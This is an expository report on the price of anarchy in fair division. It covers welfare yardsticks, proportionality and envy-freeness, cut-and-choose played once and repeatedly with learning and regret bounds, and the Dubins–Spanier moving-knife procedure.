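# The price of anarchy in fair division: how much fairness is lost when players act selfishly

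## What the price of anarchy measures, and what counts as fairness

Fair division is the study of how to split something among people who value its parts differently, such as an inheritance, the contents of a home after a divorce, land along a disputed border, or processor time on a shared computer. In the best-known procedure, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, point to an ancient version in Hesiod's *Theogony* and date the mathematical theory of fair division to Hugo Steinhaus's work during the Second World War.

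Theorists usually prove that a procedure is fair by assuming that everyone reports their preferences honestly. But people who know the rules can often do better by misreporting their preferences or choosing when to act. The *price of anarchy* compares the outcome when everyone acts selfishly in this way with the best allocation that a designer who knew everyone's preferences could impose. A price of 1 means that selfish play loses no welfare even in the worst case, a price of 2 means that it can halve the group's welfare, and for some procedures the price has no upper limit.

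### A division as a game

A fair-division game has $n$ players, something to divide, a valuation for each player and a procedure. The valuation $v_i$ assigns a number to every bundle that player $i$ might receive. The procedure sets which moves the players can make and how those moves determine who gets what. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan for those moves. In procedures where players report their preferences, a strategy is a report, true or false.

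Unless stated otherwise, each player values the whole at 1, so a bundle worth 0.3 to a player is 30% of the most they could get. Most of the theory assumes *additive* valuations, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. When the goods are divisible, economists call such valuations *linear*, and player $i$, who gets the fraction $x_{ij}$ of each good $j$, has value $\sum_j v_{ij}x_{ij}$. *Leontief* valuations are the opposite extreme. They describe goods that are useful only in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes, or the processor time and memory that a computing job needs. The player's value is $\min_j x_{ij}/v_{ij}$, where $v_{ij}$ is now the amount of good $j$ needed per unit of value, so a surplus of one good is worthless without more of the others.

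A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the most they can get given the others' strategies. If every player is choosing a best response, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and the combination is a *Nash equilibrium*. It is *pure* if nobody randomises. A stricter notion for games played in turns is the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point in the game onwards. This excludes empty threats. For example, a chooser might threaten to take the worse piece unless the cutter cuts to her liking, but once the cake is cut she has no reason to go through with it.

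These definitions do not explain how players would find an equilibrium. In *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2007) caution that a bound on the loss at equilibrium is much more persuasive when there is reason to expect players to reach equilibrium.

In a small running example, Alice and Bob divide a cake with a left half and a right half. Each of them values equal-sized pieces of the same half equally.

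| | Left half | Right half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the best allocation, Alice takes the left half, Bob takes the right, and each gets 0.9. When both play selfishly, the allocation they reach depends on the procedure.

### Three yardsticks for welfare

Calling an allocation "best" requires a way to combine the players' values into one number. *Utilitarian welfare* is the sum, *egalitarian welfare* is the value received by the worst-off player, and *Nash welfare* is the geometric mean:

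$$\sum_{i=1}^n v_i, \qquad \min_i v_i, \qquad \Big(\prod_{i=1}^n v_i\Big)^{1/n}.$$

As Brânzei and colleagues explain, these measures all belong to the family of power means, $\big(\frac1n\sum_i v_i^p\big)^{1/p}$. At $p=1$ the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks allocations exactly as the sum does. It tends to the geometric mean as $p$ goes to 0 and to the minimum as $p$ goes to minus infinity. Lowering $p$ gives more weight to people who have little. The sum can be high even when one person has nothing, while the minimum depends only on what the worst-off person receives. Nash welfare falls between the two, because it is zero if anyone gets zero but otherwise rises when any player gains, even a well-off one.

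In the running example, all three favour the same allocation, which is one reason for using that example. In other cases they can favour very different allocations. For indivisible goods, *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2024) shows that maximising another kind of welfare can, in many cases, reduce egalitarian welfare by an arbitrarily large factor. An exception is maximising Nash welfare with two players, where the factor is finite.

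A change of units also affects the measures differently. Suppose Alice gets half of the left half, worth 0.45 to her, and Bob gets everything else, worth 0.95 to him. If we rescale Alice's values so that the whole cake is worth 10 to her, and leave Bob's scale alone, her tastes stay the same. The table gives the welfare of the best allocation divided by the welfare of this one.

| Yardstick | Alice's cake worth 1 | Alice's cake worth 10 |
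| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | 1.8 / 1.4 = 1.29 | 10 / 5.45 = 1.83 |
| Egalitarian | 0.9 / 0.45 = 2.00 | 0.989 / 0.95 = 1.04 |
| Nash | 0.9 / 0.654 = 1.38 | 2.846 / 2.068 = 1.38 |

On the new scale, the utilitarian optimum gives Alice the whole cake, because even the right half is now worth 1 to her and only 0.9 to Bob. The egalitarian optimum moves most of the left half to Bob. The Nash ratio does not change, because multiplying one player's values by $c$ multiplies the Nash welfare of every allocation by $c^{1/n}$, which cancels in the ratio. Setting each player's total to 1 removes the ambiguity for the utilitarian and egalitarian measures, but this is a convention about how to compare people, and the results depend on it. Some work on shared servers uses a scale-invariant measure instead.

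### Properties that make an allocation fair

Welfare is a matter of degree, whereas an allocation either meets the classical definitions of fairness or fails them. An allocation is *proportional* if each of the $n$ players thinks their share is worth at least $1/n$ of the whole. It is *envy-free* if no player values another's share above their own.

With additive valuations, an envy-free division of everything is also proportional. A player who envies nobody values their own share at least as much as any other. Their values for the $n$ shares add up to 1, so their own share must be worth at least $1/n$ to them. For two players, the two conditions are equivalent.

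Indivisible goods break both. If two people want one painting, whoever goes without it is envious and has less than half. The usual remedy is to forgive a single good. In the notation of *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods Among Strategic Agents* (2019), an allocation that gives bundle $A_i$ to player $i$ is *envy-free up to one good*, or *EF1*, if for every pair $i, j$ there is some good $g$ in $A_j$ with

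$$v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j) - v_i(g).$$

Under EF1, any envy $i$ has towards $j$ disappears once some good is removed from $j$'s bundle. If $j$'s bundle is empty, $i$ does not envy $j$. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2019) credits Lipton and colleagues (2004) with the result that an EF1 allocation always exists. The graded version, *α-EF1*, requires only that $i$ value their own bundle at no less than $\alpha$ times what remains of $j$'s after the removal, so 1-EF1 is the same as EF1 and 0-EF1 guarantees nothing. *PROP1*, proportionality up to one good, requires that each player would have at least a proportional share if given one more good.

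Suppose Carol and Dan divide a piano, a bicycle and a camera, which Carol values at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If she gets the bicycle and Dan gets the rest, she values her share at 0.3 and his at 0.7. She envies him and has less than half the total value, but EF1 holds for her because Dan's share without the piano would be worth only 0.2 to her. If she gets only the camera, EF1 fails, because Dan's share without the piano still contains the bicycle, which she values at 0.3. Her camera is worth two-thirds of what EF1 requires. PROP1 still holds for her, because the camera and the piano together are worth 0.7 to her, which is more than half. With additive valuations, every EF1 allocation satisfies PROP1, but this example shows that the converse is false.

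### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Fix a procedure, a welfare measure $W$ and a notion of equilibrium. For an instance $I$, meaning a particular set of players with particular valuations, let $x^*_I$ be the allocation with the highest welfare and $E(I)$ the set of allocations that arise in equilibrium. The price of anarchy is

$$\max_I \; \max_{x\in E(I)} \; \frac{W(x^*_I)}{W(x)}.$$

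The price of anarchy is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, taken over the worst instance. This ratio is never below 1, and it is infinite if some equilibrium has zero welfare where a positive amount was possible. Some authors invert the ratio when players seek gains, so the 3/4 that Roughgarden and Tardos report for one bandwidth-sharing game is 4/3 in this report's convention.

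*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) introduced the measure with internet traffic in mind. In its model, each agent sends a load over one of several parallel links, and the delay on a link is the total load it carries. The paper defined the "coordination ratio" as the expected load on the busiest link in the worst equilibrium, divided by the lowest that a central planner could achieve. Computer scientists already used ratios to measure the loss from missing information (in the study of online algorithms) and from limited computing power (in the study of approximation algorithms), and this one measured the loss from missing coordination. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst because they wanted to know what a system loses by deliberately going without coordination. Papadimitriou named the ratio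 the "price of anarchy" in 2001, and the journal version of the paper, *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), adopted the name.

The *price of stability* is the same ratio with the best equilibrium in place of the worst. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* motivates it with a designer who can propose a plan but cannot enforce it. The best equilibrium is the best plan that nobody will abandon. In one of the paper's examples, $k$ people need to connect the same two points. One cable costs 1, another costs $k$, and the users of a cable split its cost equally. If everyone is on the expensive cable, each pays 1, and a person who switches alone to the cheap cable also pays 1. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, although the group spends $k$ times what it needs to. Everyone on the cheap cable is also an equilibrium, so the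 price of anarchy is $k$ and the price of stability is 1.

The price of anarchy depends on how we measure the outcome and which equilibria we allow. Roughgarden and Tardos give a scheduling game with $m$ jobs and $m$ identical machines, in which each job's owner wants an uncrowded machine. In every pure equilibrium, each job has a machine to itself, so the price is 1. It is also an equilibrium for every owner to choose a machine uniformly at random, but then some jobs can end up sharing a machine. The price for this random equilibrium grows without limit as $m$ grows, at the slow rate $\log m/\log\log m$, if we measure the load on the most crowded machine, but it is only $2-1/m$ if we measure the sum of the players' costs.

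The choice of fairness measure also matters when dividing cake. *A compositional game to fairly divide homogeneous cake* (2023) analyses a game that chains together rounds of "I cut, you choose" on a uniform cake, and finds an equilibrium in which each successive share is about half the size of the one before. The paper puts the price of anarchy at roughly $n/3$, or a little over 3 for ten players. The loss is much larger under the egalitarian measure, because the tenth player gets about a thousandth of the cake when a tenth was possible, a factor of about 100. Under a different rule for combining the rounds, an equal division is an equilibrium, and the paper gives the price of anarchy as 1. That requires every other equilibrium to be as good as the equal division, since a single perfectly fair equilibrium only guarantees that the price of stability is 1.

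### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The price of anarchy compares equilibrium with the best possible allocation, so the loss attributed to selfish play includes any loss that would have occurred even if the players were honest. Suppose Alice honestly cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, for example by putting 5/9 of the left half in one piece and the rest of the cake in the other. Bob takes the second piece, worth about 0.94 to him, and Alice gets the first, worth 0.5 to her. The values sum to 1.44, compared with 1.8 for the best allocation, so utilitarian welfare is lower by a factor of 1.25 even though both players were honest.

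To isolate the effect of strategy, we compare the equilibrium with the *truthful benchmark*, which is the allocation the procedure would produce if everyone were honest. Unlike the price of anarchy, this ratio can fall below 1, because selfish players sometimes reach a better allocation than honest ones would. For some procedures, the truthful benchmark is also the optimum. The Fisher market mechanism, for example, computes an allocation from reported preferences and maximises Nash welfare when those reports are true.

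The *price of fairness* is the welfare of the best allocation divided by the welfare of the best *fair* one. A designer with full information picks both, so strategy plays no role. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues worked it out for several definitions of fairness in *The efficiency of fair division*, using utilitarian welfare. For two players dividing a cake, requiring proportionality reduces welfare by at most a factor of $8-4\sqrt3$, about 1.07. For $n$ players, the worst-case factor grows like $\sqrt n$.

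Their lower bound comes from instances with both specialists and generalists. For example, suppose three specialists and six generalists divide three divisible goods. Each specialist values a different good at 1 and the others at 0, while each generalist values every good at 1/3. Giving each specialist the good they want yields a total value of 3. Proportionality entitles each generalist to a value of 1/9, which takes a third of a good. The six generalists therefore receive two goods' worth, which they value at 2/3 in total. The specialists share the remaining good's worth, for a total of 1. The total value falls from 3 to 5/3, a factor of 1.8.

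A short argument shows that the loss cannot be much worse than that. Call a player lucky if the best allocation gives them at least $1/\sqrt n$. If fewer than $\sqrt n$ players are lucky, the best total is below $2\sqrt n-1$, while any proportional allocation totals at least 1. If at least $\sqrt n$ players are lucky, let each of them keep a $1/\sqrt n$ fraction of their bundle, which is still worth at least $1/n$, and divide the rest among the others. Everyone then has a proportional share, and the total shrinks by a factor of at most $\sqrt n$.

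For indivisible goods, *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* showed that the price of EF1 is at least of order $\sqrt n$ and at most of order $n$. *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2020) lowered the upper bound to order $\sqrt n$ and showed that the price of PROP1 is of the same order.

Caragiannis and colleagues liken fair allocations to equilibria. They liken their measure to the price of stability because it is based on the best allocation that meets the fairness constraint. The *strong* price of fairness is based on the worst such allocation, which makes it the counterpart of the price of anarchy.

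The price of fairness can also put a lower bound on the price of anarchy. Suppose every equilibrium of a cake-cutting procedure is proportional. No equilibrium can then have more utilitarian welfare than the best proportional allocation, so if equilibria exist on the specialist-and-generalist instances, the procedure's utilitarian price of anarchy must grow at least like $\sqrt n$. The utilitarian optimum on these instances gives the generalists very little, so any procedure that guarantees them a proportional share has much lower utilitarian welfare, even when players aren't selfish. Measuring egalitarian welfare instead avoids this problem for divisible goods, because an allocation that maximises the smallest share is always proportional.

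### Loss as a ratio, loss as a weakened guarantee, and the floor

Researchers measure the damage from selfish play in two ways. They either report the welfare ratio or take a fairness property that honest play would guarantee and check how much of it still holds in equilibrium. For example, they may check whether every equilibrium is still proportional, or find the $\alpha$ for which every equilibrium is $\alpha$-EF1 with respect to the players' true values. Work on indivisible goods often takes the second approach, as in *Allocating Indivisible Goods to Strategic Agents* (2021) and *Envy Cycle Elimination with Strategic Agents* (2026).

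An allocation can satisfy a fairness property such as EF1 and still have poor egalitarian and Nash welfare. Suppose Alice values a violin at 1 and a desk at 0, while Bob values each at 0.5. If Bob gets the violin and Alice gets the desk, the allocation is EF1, because removing Bob's only good leaves Alice nothing to envy. But Alice gets zero value, while swapping the goods would give her 1 and leave Bob at 0.5. If a procedure had this allocation as an equilibrium, it could still guarantee EF1, but its egalitarian and Nash prices of anarchy would be infinite.

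Proportionality does translate into a ratio, and the argument is the simplest tool in the subject. Suppose player $i$ has a safe strategy $s_i$ that secures them at least $1/n$ whatever the others do. Take any Nash equilibrium and let $i$ alone switch to $s_i$. The switch cannot be an improvement, or this was not an equilibrium, and it yields at least $1/n$:

$$v_i(\text{equilibrium}) \;\ge\; v_i(s_i \text{ against the others' equilibrium strategies}) \;\ge\; \frac1n.$$

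So every equilibrium gives $i$ at least $1/n$. If every player has such a strategy, egalitarian welfare in equilibrium is at least $1/n$. It can never exceed 1, because each player's total value is 1, so the egalitarian price of anarchy is at most $n$. The same lower bound implies that the Nash price is at most $n$. The utilitarian price is also at most $n$, because the players' values sum to at least 1 in equilibrium and to at most $n$ in any allocation.

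The argument requires only that player $i$ has some reply worth $1/n$ to any strategies the others choose. Because the reply may depend on those strategies, this condition is slightly weaker than having a single strategy that is safe against everything. Brânzei and colleagues use the weaker condition to prove that the equilibria of two market procedures are proportional. In general, such a reply may not exist when goods are indivisible, because no rule can guarantee each of two claimants half of one painting.

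The bound of $n$ is crude, and the loss in a particular instance can be much smaller. If a procedure lets Alice and Bob each guarantee themselves a piece they value at half the cake, both get at least 0.5 in every equilibrium. The best possible allocation gives each of them 0.9, so the price of anarchy for these two is at most 1.8 on all three measures.

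## Cut-and-choose, played once and played repeatedly

In cut-and-choose, one player (Alice) cuts the cake in two, and the other (Bob) takes the piece he prefers. If Alice cuts the cake into pieces she values equally, she gets 1/2 whichever piece Bob takes. Bob can always get at least 1/2, because the two pieces together are worth 1 to him. Honest play therefore gives a proportional and envy-free division.

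Honest play favours the chooser. In the running example, an honest cut gives Alice 0.5 and Bob about 0.94. The cake runs from 0 to 1, and a player's *midpoint* is the point that divides it into two pieces the player values equally. Alice's honest cut is at her midpoint, 0.278.

### One round between players who know each other's values

Suppose Alice knows Bob's valuation. Bob's midpoint is 0.722, because the left half is worth 0.1 to him and he needs another 0.4 from the right half. If Alice cuts to the left of 0.722, Bob takes the right-hand piece and she keeps everything up to the cut, so she gains by moving the cut to the right. Once the cut passes 0.722, Bob switches to the left-hand piece, leaving Alice a piece she values at less than 0.056. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium she therefore cuts at 0.722, and Bob, who is indifferent between the two pieces, takes the one she likes less.

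For Alice to have a best cut, Bob must break the tie in her favor. Otherwise she would cut just short of 0.722, and she could always do better by moving a little closer. This matters very little in practice. If she cuts at 0.72, Bob strictly prefers the right-hand piece, which he values at 0.504, and she loses less than 0.001.

| | Alice | Bob | Sum | Smaller value | Nash welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
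| Best allocation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Honest play | 0.5 | 0.944 | 1.444 | 0.5 | 0.687 |
| Equilibrium | 0.944 | 0.5 | 1.444 | 0.5 | 0.687 |

In equilibrium, the two players swap the payoffs they would get from honest play. Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Strategic Fair Division*, note this reversal and stress that the result is still proportional and envy-free. By those two criteria, selfish play loses no fairness. However, the equilibrium falls short of the best allocation by a factor of 1.25 in utilitarian welfare, 1.31 in Nash welfare and 1.8 in egalitarian welfare.

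The egalitarian loss comes from the procedure, not from strategy. When both players value every part of the cake, honest play gives the cutter exactly 1/2 and the chooser at least 1/2, and selfish play swaps these shares. The worst-off player gets 1/2 either way, so selfish play adds no egalitarian loss relative to the truthful benchmark.

Suppose Alice and Bob prefer different halves of the cake, and each values their favourite half at $p$ and the other at $1-p$, with $p$ above 1/2. The best allocation gives both players $p$. In equilibrium Bob gets 1/2 and Alice gets $\frac32-\frac1{2p}$, so the egalitarian ratio is $2p$.

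| $p$ | Alice in equilibrium | Utilitarian ratio | Nash ratio | Egalitarian ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.667 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.833 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.944 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.98 |

As tastes become more opposed, the egalitarian ratio tends to 2. It can't go higher because the ratio for proportional procedures is at most $n$, which is 2 here. At $p=1$, the worst equilibrium has a ratio of exactly 2. Alice then cares only about the left half, so any cut between 0.5 and 0.75 gives her everything she wants. A cut at 0.75 leaves Bob with a share worth 0.5 to him, while a cut at 0.5 would give him a share worth 1 without reducing the value of hers. Both cuts are equilibria, so no fairness is lost in the best equilibrium for this pair of players.

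The other two measures can also reach 2 if Alice may make only one cut. Suppose she wants only the outer quarters of the cake and Bob wants only the middle half. Two cuts could give each of them full value. With one cut, Alice can never get more than 0.5. Cutting in the centre is an equilibrium, and it gives both players 0.5.

Subgame perfection affects who gets the surplus. Suppose Bob threatens to take whichever piece Alice wants unless she cuts at 0.5. Any other cut would give her at most 0.5, so she cuts at 0.5 and both get 0.9. This is a Nash equilibrium and gives the best allocation, but it isn't subgame perfect because Bob's threat is not credible. With a similar threat, he could demand a cut at 0.278 and get 0.944. The limit of 2 also holds for all these equilibria.

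### What the cutter needs to know

Everything above assumes that Alice knows Bob's midpoint. If she cuts at 0.722 and Bob shares her tastes, he takes the left-hand piece and she gets 0.056. Only an honest cut guarantees her half whatever Bob's tastes are. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (2019) nevertheless classes the procedure as "obviously manipulable", because a dishonest cut can have a better best case than an honest one. In its example, an honest cutter always gets 0.5, while a cutter who shifts the cut to 0.4 gets 0.75 if the chooser takes the left-hand piece.

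Even a little information about the chooser can help the cutter a lot. *Information Theoretic cutting of a cake* (2012) studies how much the cutter gains from each bit of it, between ignorance and full knowledge. In the running example, suppose Alice learns only that Bob prefers the right half to the left. She can then cut safely in the middle and get 0.9, which is 0.4 more than she would get without that yes-or-no answer. Knowing his exact midpoint would add only another 0.044.

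Theorists usually assume that players fully know each other's preferences. Brânzei and colleagues defend this assumption partly by precedent and partly by arguing that people can learn a lot about each other from historical data. In *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018) tested whether people do learn this way. Their 131 subjects divided cakes under several procedures against computer players that always played honestly. Subjects divided each cake seven times. The computer's preferences stayed the same throughout, and the experimenters revealed them before the last two rounds.

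The subjects learned their opponents' preferences in cut-and-choose, and they manipulated every procedure at least half the time, but about 80% made at least one move that was certain to hurt them. For example, after seeing the computer take the right-hand piece, some subjects moved the next cut further left, which could only shrink their share. When the subject was the cutter, cut-and-choose produced envy in 7% of cases. An honest chooser never envies the cutter, so the envy must have come from cutters who gambled and lost. Envy became rarer as subjects learned. The experiment supports the assumption that cutters can acquire the knowledge they need, but it doesn't show how a human chooser would respond to being exploited.

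### Learning a short-sighted chooser's midpoint

Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024), in *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting*, analyse a game of $T$ rounds in which the players don't initially know each other's values. In each round, Alice cuts a new, identical cake once, and Bob takes the left or right piece. They trace the problem to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who in 1995 analysed a plain cake with one cherry that Bob might or might not like, and allowed Alice only two places to cut. The 2024 paper allows any valuations whose density (value per unit of length) stays between two positive constants, $\delta$ and $\Delta$. In the running example, the densities are 0.2 and 1.8.

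The benchmark for Alice is her *Stackelberg value* $u_A^*$, which is what she gets in the one-round equilibrium by cutting at Bob's midpoint. Here it is 0.944. Her *Stackelberg regret* is her total shortfall from that benchmark,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(u_A^*-u_A^t\big),$$

where $u_A^t$ is her value in round $t$. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, her average shortfall per round shrinks to zero.

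A short-sighted Bob takes his preferred piece every time, so his midpoint is always on the same side of the cut as the piece he takes. Alice can therefore find it by binary search, each time cutting the remaining range into two parts that she values equally. In the running example, her first four cuts are at 0.278, 0.417, 0.486 and 0.688. Bob takes the right-hand piece each time, and she gets 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.938. The fifth cut, at 0.844, is to the right of Bob's midpoint, so he takes the left-hand piece and she gets only 0.031, but she now knows that his midpoint is between 0.688 and 0.844. If she cut at 0.688 from then on, she would be within 0.007 of her Stackelberg value.

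In general, after about $\log T$ rounds of search, the range that remains uncertain is worth only about $1/T$ to Alice. In the remaining rounds she cuts slightly to the safe side of that range. She loses at most 1 in each search round and about $1/T$ in each later round, so her total regret is at most of order $\log T$. Bob gets about 1/2 in all but roughly $\log T$ rounds.

### How a chooser can resist

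Bob can protect himself by sometimes taking the piece he likes less. Brânzei and colleagues measure this sacrifice by his regret, the total value he loses compared with taking the better piece every time. If Bob's regret is at most of order $T^\alpha$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and Alice knows $\alpha$, she has a strategy with regret of order at most $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}\log T$. No strategy can achieve a smaller exponent.

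Alice still searches, but more cautiously. She divides the current range into six parts of equal value to her, cuts many times at each of the five points between them, and takes Bob's majority choice at each point as his answer. Far from his midpoint, Bob would lose too much value by choosing the worse piece often enough to change the majority. He can falsify the answer only at a point close to his midpoint, so she keeps three adjacent parts, which allows for one false answer, and repeats the process on them.

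The exponent can't be lower because Bob's lies near his midpoint hurt Alice far more than they hurt him. Suppose she cuts at 0.712, a little to the left of his midpoint. The right-hand piece is worth 0.518 to him and the left-hand piece 0.482. If he takes the left, he loses 0.037 and she loses 0.885, about 24 times as much. Bob therefore acts as if his midpoint were closer to Alice's by about $T^{(\alpha-1)/2}$, and lies this way about $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$ times. His losses add up to order $T^\alpha$, which is within his budget, while hers are of order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$. This delays her, but her average still approaches the Stackelberg value because the exponent is below 1.

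If Alice doesn't know $\alpha$, she can still keep her regret to order $T/\log T$, but her average regret per round then shrinks very slowly, on the order of $1/\log T$. If her strategy guarantees regret of order $T^\beta$, with $\beta$ below 1, against choosers who sacrifice little, then some chooser who sacrifices up to order $T^\beta$ can make her regret proportional to $T$.

The proof uses a chooser who imitates an honest chooser with a different midpoint. Alice values everything to the left of the imitator's true midpoint at 5/6, but cutting at the honest chooser's midpoint would give her only 2/3. She could tell the two apart only by cutting between the midpoints, where the honest chooser would leave her with less than 1/3. A strategy that guarantees low regret against the honest chooser can't make many such cuts, so the imitator can keep copying him throughout, and Alice loses at least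 1/6 per round on average.

These results depend on the lower limit on density. If Bob places almost no value on the cake just beside his midpoint, he can misrepresent where the midpoint is and lose very little.

### When the cutter can make several cuts

Extra cuts can raise Alice's Stackelberg value, as in the example where she wants the outer quarters of the cake, but they also make Bob's preferences harder to learn. With one cut, she only needs to learn the cut position that makes Bob indifferent. With two, each left cut has its own matching right cut that would make Bob indifferent, and she has to search across all these pairs. Brânzei and Phillips (2026), in *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert*, worked out how much this slows her learning. The table shows how her regret grows when the number of cuts is fixed. The first two columns ignore logarithmic factors, except in the last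 row.

| Cuts per round | Short-sighted Bob | Bob with known regret $T^\alpha$ | Bob with unknown regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $\log T$ | $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$ | $T/\log T$ |
| 2 | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{(2+\alpha)/3}$ | $T/\log T$ |
| 3 or more | $\sqrt T$ | between $T^{(2+\alpha)/3}$ and $T^{(3+\alpha)/4}$ | $T/\log T$ |
| Any two pieces | at least $T/\log^2 T$ | | |

In the last row, Alice may divide the cake into any two measurable pieces, however intricate. She learns only one bit from Bob's choice each round, which is too little to find the best division quickly, even though he isn't trying to hide anything. It is not known whether her average shortfall in that game shrinks to zero.

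### Holding the other player to half

An allocation is *equitable* if both players put the same value on their own shares. The one-round equilibrium in the running example is not equitable, since one player values their share at 0.944 and the other values theirs at 0.5. Brânzei and colleagues show that in the repeated game, either player can act alone to push both players' average values towards 1/2.

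Bob's strategy is the simpler one. If he just alternated between left and right, Alice would cut at whichever end of the cake left him with nothing. Instead, he mentally divides the cake into about $\sqrt T$ intervals that he values equally, and alternates separately within each interval. Two successive cuts in the same interval are at almost the same place, and he takes the left-hand piece once and the right-hand piece once. Over the pair of rounds, each player gets close to the value of one whole cake. Whatever Alice does,

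$$\frac{u_B}{T}\ge\frac12-\frac1{\sqrt T},\qquad \frac{u_A}{T}\le\frac12+\Big(\frac{\Delta}{2\delta}+2\Big)\frac1{\sqrt T},$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the players' totals over all rounds. In the running example, after 10,000 rounds Bob averages at least 0.49 and Alice at most 0.565.

Alice's strategy is harder because she has to keep Bob's average value down to about 1/2 without knowing his valuation. She keeps a list of possible valuations that comes arbitrarily close to every valuation Bob could have. For each one, she tracks the average value that a player with that valuation would have received from the pieces Bob took. She weights each valuation whose average is above 1/2 by the amount of the excess, then cuts so that the two pieces have equal weighted total value. Whichever piece Bob takes, the averages above 1/2 drift back towards it. This adapts a method that David Blackwell published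 in 1956 for steering a long-run average into a target region.

Alice includes her own valuation in the list. A Bob with that valuation would get exactly the value she doesn't, so holding him to 1/2 secures 1/2 for her. Her average is at least 1/2 minus a term of order $1/\sqrt T$, and Bob's is at most 1/2 plus a term of order $1/\ln T$. The bound on Bob's average is very weak. With the running example's densities, it is $\frac12+20/\ln(2T/5)$, which exceeds 1 until about $6\times10^{17}$ rounds and so rules out nothing before then. Alice's guarantee therefore matters mainly as $T$ grows without bound, whereas Bob's is useful at realistic lengths.

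Bob's equalising strategy achieves equitability by levelling down. It lowers Alice's average payoff from 0.944 to about 0.5, while Bob still averages about 0.5, as he does when he plays short-sightedly against an expert cutter. Brânzei and colleagues compare this to spiteful bidding in auctions, where bidders are unhappy if others do too well. When each player gets 1/2, their total falls from 1.444 to 1, which is worse than the best allocation by a factor of 1.8 on all three welfare measures. The best allocation is also equitable, at 0.9 each, but to reach it Alice would have to keep cutting in the middle without trying to take more. The theorems describe what a player can force alone, and neither player can force this allocation.

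### Choosing before seeing the cut

In the simultaneous version, Bob commits to left or right before he sees where Alice has cut, so she can no longer rely on getting her Stackelberg value. To get it, she would need Bob to take the piece he prefers. But if she could predict his choice, she would do even better by cutting at the end of the cake and leaving him nothing, so Bob has to be unpredictable to avoid this.

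If Bob flips a fair coin, each player is equally likely to get either piece, and so expects 1/2 wherever Alice cuts. Every equilibrium of a single simultaneous round also gives both players an expected value of 1/2. If Bob favoured one side, Alice would cut to leave that side empty, and he would want to switch. So he must choose each side with equal probability, which gives Alice 1/2, and he will do that only if both sides are worth 1/2 to him on average. Moving simultaneously therefore removes both the cutter's advantage and the surplus.

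Players can reach the same averages without working any of this out. In *fictitious play*, a learning rule from the 1950s, each player gives the best response to the frequencies of the other's past actions. If Bob has taken the right-hand piece more often than the left, Alice cuts at the far right, hoping to keep the whole cake. Bob takes the left-hand piece if it has been worth more to him on average. Brânzei and colleagues prove that the players' average payoffs converge to 1/2 at a rate of order $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, Alice's average is within 0.064 of 1/2 and Bob's is within 0.032. The outcome is equitable only on average, because Alice cuts at one end or the other in nearly every round, which gives one player the whole cake and the other nothing.

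## Cake cutting among several people: the moving knife and general protocols

Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier published a procedure in 1961 that divides a cake among any number of people. A referee moves a knife slowly over it from left to right. When the piece to the left of the knife is worth $1/n$ of the cake to a player, that player calls "cut", takes the piece and leaves. The others continue with the rest of the cake, and each now calls when the piece to the left of the knife is worth $1/(n-1)$ of what remained at the start of the round. The last player takes what is left.

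Honest play produces a proportional division. When the first player leaves, the others value the piece that player took at no more than $1/n$, because otherwise one of them would have called earlier. The rest of the cake is therefore worth at least $(n-1)/n$ to each of them, so a $1/(n-1)$ share of it is worth at least $1/n$. The same argument works in every later round.

However, a player who has left has no influence over the later cuts and may envy someone else's piece. Suppose Alice values every part of the cake equally, while Bob and Carol care almost only about its last third. Alice calls at 1/3 and leaves. Bob and Carol both consider 5/6 the halfway point of the rest, so one of them takes the piece from 1/3 to 5/6. Alice values that piece at 1/2 and her own at 1/3.

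### Waiting to call "cut"

A player who knows the others' values can gain by waiting, because the piece to the left of the knife keeps growing, but she risks someone else calling first. *Equilibrium Analysis in Cake Cutting* (Brânzei and Miltersen, 2013) gives an example in which one player values the cake evenly and the other wants only the last quarter. Honest play gives the first player half the cake. If she waits until the knife reaches 3/4, she gets 0.75 and the other player still gets everything he wants. She can get almost 0.875 by waiting until just before 7/8, where he would honestly call, but this leaves him with about half of what he wants.

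Brânzei and Miltersen analyse a simplified game in which each player chooses a threshold for every round and calls when the piece to the left of the knife reaches that value. A fixed order of priority settles ties. If every player places some value on every part of the cake, every pure equilibrium is envy-free and gives each player one connected piece. Conversely, every envy-free division of the whole cake into connected pieces results from an equilibrium under some order of priority. Such a division always exists, so the game has a pure equilibrium under at least one order.

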